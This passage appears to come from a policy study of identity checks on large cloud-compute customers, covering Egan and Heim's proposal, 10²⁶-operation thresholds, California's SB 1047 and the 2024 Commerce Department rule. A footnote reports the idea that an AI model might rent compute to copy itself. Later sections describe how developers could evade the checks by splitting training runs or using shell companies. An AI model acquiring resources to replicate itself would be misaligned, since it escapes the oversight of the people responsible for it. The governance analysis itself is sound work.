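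Whittlestone, Avin, Heim and two other researchers had already made a similar proposal earlier that year, after the British government published a review of the country's need for computing power. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* criticized the review for not addressing how to govern the use of that power. It proposed that providers of very large amounts of compute should have to know their customers, as banks must. Providers might, for example, check customers against blacklists or investigate whether the compute could contribute to human rights abuses. The researchers expected this to affect only "a handful of customers". Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, also called for such checks in 2023.

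### The gap they wanted to close

Egan and Heim's most immediate concern was China. The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them over the internet, and cloud companies had no duty to report it. Egan and Heim thought the government needed to know how common this was before deciding what to forbid.

They also worried that future models might help people without expert training make biological weapons, or might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to take safety precautions, but the promises were voluntary and the government had no good way to check them. Officials could use cloud records to see which companies were training the largest models, and to compare what a developer told them with the amount of compute it had used.

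In a footnote, Egan and Heim suggested that a customer might be an AI model trying to get more computing power so that it could copy itself. This would be harder if every large customer had to prove that it was a real legal entity.

### What providers would collect and report

A cloud company would ask a large customer for its proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would collect aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. It would check all this against government registries. It would also ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to.

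The provider would then monitor how the customer used the chips, without looking at the customer's code or data. If a company said it would run a finished chatbot but its usage looked like training, the provider would reassess it. The provider would also keep records of every large customer it had accepted or refused.

Most of this information would stay with the provider. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim suggested several warning signs:

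- The customer is on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that US firms need a licence to supply.
- The customer has strong ties to a country of concern. Evidence might include internet addresses there, or a manager's post at one of its research institutes.
- The source of the customer's money is unclear.
- The customer wants far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced current models.

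Banks also watch for unusually large transactions, but here the size of an order could matter even if nothing else about it was suspicious. An honest developer attempting the next generation of models would trigger this warning as easily as a dangerous one. This fits Egan and Heim's aim of alerting the government to sudden advances, whoever made them.

The scheme is closer to the "Know Your Customer" proposal that US bank regulators withdrew in 1999 than to the narrower identity rule imposed on banks in 2003. Like the withdrawn proposal, it would make firms look into customers' money and behaviour as well as their names. But the bank proposal covered everyone with an account, while Egan and Heim had a few large companies in mind.

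Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with help from bodies such as BIS and FinCEN. The unit would set the threshold, review it regularly, and be able to order a provider to suspend a customer. Drawing on the history of banking, they recommended substantial penalties for deliberate violations, and they suggested rewards for employees who reported them. Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the rule that banks report cash transactions, and many banks ignored it until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

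### Why they preferred cloud controls to chip controls

In July 2023 a member of Congress introduced a bill to stop US firms from giving anyone in China remote access to the restricted chips. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban. They expected that American cloud companies would lose business and that Chinese developers would be encouraged to build their own hardware or rent computing power in countries where the US could not monitor them.

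The researchers regarded remote access as easier to control than physical chips. A foreign buyer can resell a chip, or combine it with thousands of others in a military data centre, and the seller can't get it back. A rented chip stays in the provider's building. The provider knows how many hours each customer uses because it has to bill for them, and it can end the rental at any time. In December 2023, Heim and Egan made the same case to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They recommended refusing large amounts of compute only to organisations on the Entity List for the time being, and extending the restrictions if new models proved dangerous.

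This is a good argument for controlling a training run while it is in progress. It is weaker once training ends, because a trained model is a file that the customer can download, and closing the customer's account would not get it back. The provider or the government would have to recognise the danger before training finished, even though the provider cannot see what the model is learning.

### What 10²⁶ operations means in practice

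Egan and Heim first suggested a threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Later that month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan supported the higher threshold in their December comment because it excluded every existing model but would cover the next generation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny by 2025.

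The figure is easier to grasp as a rental order. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Real training runs leave part of that capacity idle, and Heim and Egan assumed 40% utilisation, which gives 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The rest is division:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

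At $5 per chip-hour, the price they used, this comes to about $350 million. The table applies the same arithmetic to some imaginary customers.

| Customer's H100 chips | Rental period | Chip-hours | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 year | 0.56 million | 0.8% |
| 512 | 1 year | 4.5 million | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 69 million | 100% |
| 48,000 | 60 days | 69 million | 100% |
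| 100,000 | 29 days | 69 million | 100% |

In 2023, customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. A customer renting exactly 512 would take more than 15 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organisations worldwide that trained models on that scale, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that only a few companies do so, each once or twice a year.

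Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below the threshold or far above it. They proposed that the provider's billing system issue warnings when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would have to complete its checks before the customer reached 100%, or cut off access.

One objection is that a cloud company would already know who was spending $350 million with it. Heim and Egan accepted that providers already examine such customers closely, but replied that some companies do only what the law requires and that a common rule would produce consistent reports for the government. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the purpose of the scheme, because for most customers above the threshold the main effect would be to let the government learn what the provider already knew.

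The number of customers above the threshold has probably grown since then. Info Data, drawing on an Epoch AI estimate, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10²⁷ operations. That is nearly ten times the threshold, so a developer can now use much less compute than the leading developers and still exceed it. Developers also use compute on experiments and failed attempts, which Egan and Heim estimated could bring the total to between two and four times the compute in the final training run.

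### Four roles for cloud companies

A provider that counts only chip-hours cannot tell training from other uses. A company that rents 10,000 H100s to answer customers' questions will pass 69 million chip-hours within ten months without training anything. Heim and colleagues considered this problem in a March 2024 paper that proposed four roles for compute providers in AI regulation.

As securers, providers protect models from theft with measures ranging from guards to firewalls. Heim and colleagues thought the existing measures would stop most opportunistic thieves but not hackers working for a state. As record keepers, providers store information about customers and their use of the hardware, so that investigators can trace a dangerous model to the people who made it. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether those customers are using the chips as claimed. As enforcers,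 they refuse or withdraw service when a customer breaks the rules.

Verification is the hardest of these tasks. Chips training a large model exchange enormous amounts of data with one another in regular patterns but send little to the outside world. Chips serving a chatbot send a steady stream of short messages to many addresses and are often less busy at night. A provider can measure this traffic without reading it. In one experiment, software using such measurements distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cautioned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

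Heim and colleagues also wanted the checks to cover American customers. Biden's order relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, and the rule the Commerce Department proposed under it in January 2024 applied only to foreign customers. An American company had to report its own large training runs, but no one independent would verify the report. The researchers thought Congress would probably have to pass a law to give cloud companies that job.

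### Ways around the checks

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a model that once took 10²⁶ operations came to need only a tenth as many, a developer could train it on 1,000 H100s in 289 days, for about $35 million at the 2023 price. Egan and Heim would have the government lower the threshold as training became more efficient, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models. But each reduction would require more customers to identify themselves, which would weaken the claim that the scheme affects almost nobody. They also conceded that some models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing much compute. They left those models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would produce too much information to be useful.

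A developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of someone using AI to search for vulnerabilities in code. A cloud company might notice the unusual amount of compute, but only if honest customers don't start using just as much. The paper expresses doubt that monitoring customers' activity on the scale required would be legally or commercially viable. Egan and Heim had deliberately limited their scheme to training and mentioned oversight of later use only as a possible future step.

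Cloud companies' records don't cover developers that train on their own chips, a limit that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also identifies. The gap is large because these developers include Google and Meta. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply inside such companies, but admitted that data centre staff would have a strong incentive to help their colleagues hide things. They suggested protecting whistleblowers and sending in government inspectors. With inspectors, the state would be checking the developer directly, without the advantage of an independent intermediary.

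Bank customers who want to avoid a cash report split a large deposit into small ones, and a developer could similarly split a training run among several cloud providers. Suppose it rents 10,000 H100s from one provider for 100 days, then moves the partly trained model to a second provider for another 100 days and to a third for 100 more. Each provider sees about 35% of the 10²⁶-operation threshold, too little to trigger even the first warning, but the whole run exceeds the threshold.

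Heim and colleagues replied that each generation of models takes roughly ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to split the work among more than ten providers to train the next one unnoticed, and few companies can supply that much compute. This holds for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but three providers are enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues therefore also wanted providers to check how fast customers used compute, since an order for 10,000 chips at once is conspicuous even if it lasts only 100 days.

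Providers could also compare their customer lists. Egan and Heim recommended doing this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the rest. Because competitors who exchange information about customers may break antitrust law, Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what it would allow. The cypherpunks had hoped that cryptography would stop firms from pooling what they knew about people, but this method would help firms do so for the customers they shared.

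A banned customer could set up a shell company and rent compute through it. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected this to become harder, because American companies would soon have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The US has since abandoned that requirement for domestic companies, so a cloud provider would have to do more itself to investigate who owns its customers. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials investigate some large customers directly, which is feasible while there are only a few.

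By 2026 researchers were still discussing identity checks for cloud customers mainly as a proposal. Despite their weaknesses, the checks would have some use, because a developer who splits or disguises a training run to avoid them loses time and money. But a well-funded organisation determined to hide could probably do so, and the checks would work best on companies that did not mind being identified.

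### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Timothy May had accepted that untraceable money would lead to some contract killings, partly because he thought governments killed far more people. Many AI safety researchers fear that a small group could one day use a destructive technology to kill more people than any war has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

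Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

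His hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. The danger comes from three conditions combined: police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them to act together, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they themselves would suffer greatly.

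If a black ball gave such people the means, Bostrom thought that only constant worldwide surveillance could provide general protection. He expected even people who distrust government surveillance to accept much more of it if that were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He said it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false, but he didn't claim that it was true. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post, quotes his conclusion that these reflections give a "pro tanto reason" (one that other considerations may outweigh) for stronger surveillance and preventive policing.

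Bostrom also discussed narrower measures, including one that closely resembles identity checks in the cloud. A government could allow only a few closely monitored companies to own machines that make DNA and have everyone else order from those companies. Cloud providers could play the same role for AI chips.

The parallel holds only as long as dangerous AI is expensive. Bostrom's bomb is frightening because anyone could build it, whereas a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs hundreds of millions of dollars. While that remains true, a government can monitor a few companies and leave everyone else alone. If ordinary people could train an equally dangerous model on a few chips, or download one, checking the largest customers would not help. Bostrom's argument would then support monitoring everyone, which is what the cypherpunks feared.

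For now, a person could consistently oppose records of everyday purchases and support checks on the largest cloud customers. Hal Finney mainly objected to files that revealed how individuals lived. A record that a company rented 48,000 chips for two months reveals little about anyone's private life, although the scheme also asks for the owners' home addresses. May would have been much harder to persuade because he wanted to weaken the state's control over companies as well as individuals.

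### Who made the proposals, and who disagreed

Little suggests that the policy researchers had ever been cypherpunks. Heim had a background in computer engineering. Egan, a director in the Australian prime minister's department, was on leave and studying at Harvard. Their October paper draws on bank regulation, export controls and studies of AI, and cites neither the cypherpunks nor Bostrom.

Bostrom is the clearest personal link. He was a prominent Extropian in the 1990s, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim worked, grew out of the institute Bostrom directed at Oxford. Ideas may have spread that way. But his presence on the Extropian list doesn't show that he ever opposed identity checks at banks, so it is weak evidence of a change of mind.

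Hanson (2018), another former Extropian, doubted in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* that technology was making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom described. He also warned against relying too heavily on governance. A world that gave one authority the power to prevent every catastrophe would have little protection if that authority went wrong.

People who want stricter control of AI also disagree about what the checks are for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines identity checks with a "pause button". Only verified and approved users could get enough compute to train a frontier model, and governments could use the same system to stop such training. Egan and Heim had a more limited aim. They wanted to protect the American cloud industry and warned against broad bans, though they said their scheme could later help enforce safety rules. A critic could fairly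 argue that a system built to identify a few customers would make a much stricter policy easier to introduce.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also calls checks on compute "a natural extension of [KYC's] success in finance". The evidence from banking doesn't support that much confidence. Egan and Heim were more careful, and discussed the banks' high costs, the years of poor compliance and the customers who learned to stay below the reporting threshold.

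### California's SB 1047

California came close to making such checks law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill on the safety of large AI models, whose sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety organisation. Most of the bill concerned developers, who would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut down their models and hire outside auditors. By its first committee hearing in April, it also included duties for "those providing the computing power", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

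The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required anyone operating a "computing cluster" to have written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a "covered model". The operator had to obtain the customer's identifying information and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and give them to the state attorney general on request. It also had to be able to shut down the computers the customer was using. A California State Assembly committee called these duties "know your customer" requirements.

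The clause applied to both American and foreign customers, so it went further than the federal proposal of that January, but it did not cover small customers. A covered model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, or an adaptation of such a model made with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million.

As computing became cheaper, a model could have met the law's condition on operations but not its condition on cost. If 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours, they cost $100 million when an H100 rents for about $1.44 an hour. Below that price, the law would not cover a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations.

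The definition of a computing cluster left a larger gap. A cluster had to have a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. Counting the chip's faster but less precise arithmetic would reduce that number, but not to 10,000. A provider could therefore have rented a customer 10,000 H100s for 289 days, enough to train a covered model, from a cluster too small for the clause to apply. Biden's executive order used the same threshold to require owners to report their clusters, and Heim and colleagues had pointed out that this threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models.

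Both houses passed the bill at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to a KYC rule with a compute threshold. Egan and Heim had argued that a threshold should address one kind of risk and that different rules should address the others.

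A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The California Legislature's (2025) summary of the bill lists no duties for companies that rent out computing power. SB 53 did keep the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. California now relies mainly on developers' own disclosures and on whistleblowers, without the independent check that Heim and colleagues had hoped cloud companies would provide.

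## The 2024 US proposed rule for cloud providers

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The proposal came about three months after Egan and Heim published their scheme, but it mostly carried out an order that President Trump had signed in 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers. The part about AI training was a late addition.

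### Two executive orders

In April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, using the same 1977 emergency-powers law that the Treasury later used to sanction Tornado Cash. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump built on that declaration with Executive Order 13984 (White House, 2021).

Hackers had often destroyed the evidence before American officials could get a provider's records. Trump's order therefore told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and allowing the secretary to restrict or ban accounts linked to hacking.

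In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked the public how to do this. It received 21 comments, while the FDIC alone had received over 250,000 on the "Know Your Customer" proposal for banks. Commenters generally supported verifying all new customers, though some thought skilled hackers would get around any check. Others warned that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. Many hoped the department would excuse companies that followed good security practice, and it later included an exemption of this kind.

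The Biden administration kept Trump's order and, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, committed in its national cybersecurity strategy to putting it into effect. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which added two duties for cloud companies. They would have to report foreigners who used their servers to train certain large AI models, and make sure that foreign resellers verified their own customers.

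Biden based these additions on the 2015 emergency too, as the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) explained. That is probably why the AI report covered only models that could help with cyberattacks, although Egan and Heim had also worried about biological weapons and about Chinese companies' access to restricted chips.

### A wide definition of cloud services

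The proposal's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) included free trials. It also covered whole machines and virtual machines, each a share of a physical machine that several customers use at once.

The Bureau of Industry and Security read its definition broadly because hackers use many kinds of service. It included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay users' traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else. It also included services that look up the numerical address behind a website's name, but not companies that register those names. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the wording could cover almost any online service where people enter information.

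The proposal set no minimum amount of computing for identity checks, so even a student in Lisbon hosting a blog on a free trial would have had to identify herself. Egan and Heim had wanted to identify the few customers who could train a frontier model. The department was instead targeting hackers, who need only a few cheap servers, so a high threshold would have defeated its purpose.

The duties applied to any "U.S. person" who sold these services, including American resellers. The term covered citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A French engineer in Chicago, for example, would not have counted as a foreign customer. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies did not count as providers, an exclusion several commenters had requested in 2021.

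### What the provider had to find out

Each provider would write its own customer identification program (CIP), as banks do. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to collect at least:

- the customer's name, including any other names a company trades under;
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction whose law it is organised under and the names of its beneficial owners;
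- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer reaches the account, with the date and time of each visit.

An IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet. A provider would keep recording a customer's IP addresses for as long as the customer used the account, so its file would gradually show when and from where the customer worked. A wallet address can also reveal more than it seems to, because Bitcoin's ledger is public.

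The proposal was inconsistent about whether providers had to collect basic details from American customers. The department wrote in the introduction that providers would collect these details from all customers but verify only the foreign ones, while the rule itself set the minimum list of details only for foreign customers and foreign owners. The difference might have been small in practice, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, and it would have had to make reasonable efforts to confirm the identity of anyone who claimed to be a U.S. person.

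The department left out national identification numbers, which American banks must collect. Commenters had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome and wasn't needed to identify someone. It also asked whether companies could verify the same information while better protecting privacy.

If the customer was a company, the provider also had to identify the company's beneficial owners, defined as people who owned or controlled at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. This dealt with the simplest way around the checks, setting up a company in Delaware. The company would be a U.S. person, but its account would still be subject to the rule if its owner was a foreigner abroad.

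The 25% ownership threshold alone would have been easy to avoid. If four foreign investors each held 24% of a company and an American held the remaining 4%, none would reach it. The provider would then have to work out who controlled the company. The department had not defined "substantial control" and asked for comments on what it should mean.

Providers could verify customers with documents, by other means, or both, as long as they could form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. A provider's program had to state when it would refuse or close the account of a customer it could not verify, and what help it offered to honest customers who had failed the check. The rule called for verification before the account opened, but it also let providers set terms for using an account while checks continued. The department asked for comments on whether to allow this.

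Providers would have to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, compared with five years after closure for banks. They would also have to limit access to employees who needed the records for their work, and protect the records with encryption or similar methods.

### Resellers and annual certificates

A hacker could have avoided these identity checks by renting American servers through a foreign reseller. The proposed rule would therefore have required American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers maintained identification programs of the same standard. A provider with evidence that a reseller was not checking its customers, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have had to end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed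 the problem.

The proposed rule in effect asked American cloud providers to police firms in countries where the Commerce Department had no inspectors. Providers would lose business if they did this strictly, and they might not find any evidence of violations if they never looked closely.

Each year, every provider would have to certify that it had reviewed and updated its program. It would also have to tell the department how many customers it had, which foreign resellers it used, and what tools it had for detecting hacking and large training runs. If it had foreign customers it could not verify, it would have to report how many accounts they held and when it would close those accounts. New providers would have to file their first certification before taking on a foreign customer.

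The certificates did not have to name the verified customers. Providers kept those details until law enforcement asked for them, much as banks do with identity records.

### Exemptions, special measures and penalties

A provider could ask the commerce secretary to exempt it from the identity checks if it had a good programme for deterring abuse. It would have to list warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, watch for them, and respond, for instance by suspending the account or calling the police. The secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators technical evidence, and whether it had joined a consortium of companies that pooled data in ways that protect privacy.

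An exempt provider could have asked its customers fewer questions, but it would have had to monitor their activity more closely. A customer who cared about privacy might well have preferred an identity check to that monitoring. The secretary could have withdrawn an exemption at any time, and exempt providers would still have had to file the AI report.

The secretary could also take "special measures", a term from the PATRIOT Act, which gives the Treasury similar powers against countries and banks it suspects of money laundering. If a significant number of people in a country used American servers for hacking, or supplied them to hackers, the secretary could ban or restrict accounts for everyone there. The secretary could do the same to a person or company with a pattern of such conduct.

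A country-wide ban would have hurt many innocent people, so the secretary would first have had to consult other departments and weigh the effect on legitimate business and on American providers' ability to compete. Each measure would have lapsed after a year unless the secretary extended it. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, which made the power nearly useless against an attack already under way. The power might still have pressured a government that tolerated hackers, or a reseller that depended on American servers.

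The penalties came from the 1977 law. A company that broke the rules could face a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### The report on AI training

The AI report worked differently from the identity checks. It covered any foreign person who trained a large AI model that might be useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity", the proposal's term for hacking and similar attacks.

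| | Identity checks | AI training report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Order 13984, with Order 14110 adding checks by foreign resellers | Order 14110 |
| Customers covered | Foreign customers of any size | Foreign customers training a model that meets technical conditions |
| Where the customer's details go | They stay with the provider | The provider sends them to the Commerce Department |
| Exemption for good security practice | Possible | None |

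A model would have qualified only if it could help with some part of a cyberattack. The department's examples included finding flaws in software, choosing targets, spreading disinformation, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets). Almost any capable language model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so this condition would have excluded very few models.

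Technical conditions were to set the real limit on the reporting duty, but the department left them to later notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It said they might include a compute threshold but gave no figure. Order 14110 had set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to apply until the secretary decided. The department planned to issue the conditions as interpretive rules, which US agencies can normally adopt without asking for public comment. Companies therefore had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would cover.

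A provider had to report when it had "knowledge" of such a training run. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explained that knowledge included awareness that a run was highly probable, which regulators could infer if a company had deliberately avoided finding out. The provider also had to describe in its annual certificate how it detected large training runs, so the department evidently expected some monitoring.

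The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several examples of how the reporting requirement would apply. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The American company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a qualifying model. In another, an American company starts training a model for a foreign customer, and the model does not meet the conditions for reporting. The duty to report begins if the company later changes the training method or learns something about the model that makes it expect the model to meet those conditions.

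### One customer from sign-up to report

Suppose the rule had taken effect with 10²⁶ operations as the only technical condition. Fjordtekst, an imaginary company in Bergen, Norway, wants to train a language model. One of its founders, Kari, owns 45% of it and the other, Jonas, owns 30%. Employees own the rest in small stakes.

1. On 10 January Fjordtekst applies for a free trial with an American provider. The provider asks for the company's name, address and contact details, the jurisdiction it is organised under, and the places from which its staff will log in. It asks Kari and Jonas for their details too, because each owns at least 25%.
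2. The provider finds the company in the Norwegian business register and checks both founders' passports. It then opens the account and starts recording the IP address and time of every login.
3. On 1 March Fjordtekst signs a contract for 20,000 H100 chips for 150 days and tells the provider what model it will train. This comes to 72 million chip-hours. On Heim and Egan's assumptions of 40% utilisation and $5 an hour, it amounts to about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and costs $360 million.
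4. The provider has until 16 March, 15 days after the signing, to send its report. This contains the identity details, including how Fjordtekst is paying, and the estimated number of operations. It also gives the planned dates of the run, 1 April to 28 August, and the type of chip.
5. The report must also describe how the finished model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, will be kept safe. It must list any breaches in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to a model's weights or source code.
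6. If the department wants to know more, the provider has 15 days to answer each request.
7. Fjordtekst closes its account on 30 September. The provider can delete the identity records two years later.

Fjordtekst does not need permission to start on 1 April. The proposal would not have let the department stop a training run simply because it was large. The department would have needed special measures or another law to intervene.

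Much of the report would also have depended on Fjordtekst's honesty. The provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, but it has to ask the customer about past breaches and where the finished model will go. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to act as a check on what AI developers tell the government, but on those questions the provider would mainly have passed on the developer's answers.

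If Fjordtekst had rented the chips through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would have had 15 days to report to the American provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal. If the founders had signed the contract through a new subsidiary in Ohio, they would still have faced identity checks as its foreign owners. Splitting the work among three providers might have avoided a report. A company in Ohio with American owners could have trained the same model without its provider reporting anything.

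A provider that knew about the contract and did not report it could have faced a civil fine of up to $720 million, twice the contract's $360 million value, if the department treated the whole contract as the transaction behind the violation.

### What the department expected it to cost

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. For the lower number, the department counted only a core group of American cloud providers, assuming that they sold everything directly. For the upper number, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data. It admitted that most of them probably did not resell cloud services, but it had no figures on how many did. About 99% of these resellers were small businesses with 500 employees or fewer.

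Estimated compliance costs ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide because the department varied the number of firms, how many of them would need to do new work, and how long that work would take. The average cost per firm was about $11,000 a year at the lower end and $93,000 at the upper end.

The department assumed that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and file the records. That seems reasonable for one person with a passport, but optimistic for a company with owners in several countries. The department also allowed 20 minutes for an AI report, though the provider would have to describe the customer's security arrangements and past breaches.

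The department's estimate of the government's own cost appears to contain an arithmetic error. It assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the department gave the total as $409,200.

The cost totals left out what foreign resellers would spend on compliance and any business that American providers would lose to foreign competitors. The department could not estimate the value of the benefits because it did not know how many attacks involved rented servers. It argued that attacks were costly and becoming more frequent. This shows that a rule would pay for itself if it stopped many attacks, but it is not evidence that the proposed rule would do so. The department also rejected an exemption for small providers because hackers could have switched to them.

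### What became of the proposal

The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment on the proposed rule (Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). At the end of that year, the department still planned to finish the rule and listed it at the final rule stage of its regulatory agenda (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule*, 2024). Agencies use that stage for rules they expect to complete within 12 months (Congressional Research Service, *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*).

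Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Order 14110 the same day, but left his own 2021 order, Order 13984, in place. That March, the White House (2025) listed Order 13984 among the measures taken under the 2015 emergency. Trump extended the emergency for another year on 24 March 2026. The notice of that extension, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), lists Order 13984 again and does not mark it as revoked, as it does Order 14110, so the order is still in force.

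The department appears neither to have finalised the proposal nor to have formally withdrawn it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still classed it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By September 2025 it was no longer among the proposed and final rules in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the agenda in July 2026 by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention it among pending, completed or withdrawn rules, but covers only rules that affect trade.

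The cloud proposal's disappearance from the agenda suggests that the department had stopped treating it as a priority, though the agenda is an imperfect guide to what officials are working on. In September 2025 the agenda still listed, at the final rule stage, a separate plan to make American AI developers report their large training runs, even though that plan also came from the revoked order. In 2026 the bureau used export controls, rather than the cloud proposal, to deal with the remote use of AI chips.

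The revocation of Order 14110 removed the AI report's only legal basis, so the department would need a new order or other authority to revive it. The duty to make foreign resellers check their customers also came from that order, but the department might be able to defend it under Order 13984 of 2021, which refers to verifying people who sublet American servers as well as those who rent them directly. The identity checks on providers' own foreign customers, the exemptions and the special measures are all based on Order 13984, so the department could still adopt them. However, that order only told the secretary to propose such rules, which the department did in January 2024.

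## Privacy objections to identifying cloud customers, and the replies

If the department revives the identity checks, it will face the objections people raised in 2024. Akin Gump reported that the department received 522 submissions on the proposal, compared with 21 in 2021.

Companies and their trade associations supplied much of the detailed criticism, and they had money at stake as well as their customers' privacy. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* (2024), Microsoft and Google Cloud asked the department to back away from its proposal. Microsoft had called for identity checks in 2023, but it had large AI customers in mind. The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers of every size, so Microsoft's two positions are compatible.

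Civil-liberties groups objected less strongly than the cypherpunks had. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. It asked the department to collect less data and keep it for a shorter time, but did not oppose all identity checks.

### Dissidents, journalists and anonymous speech

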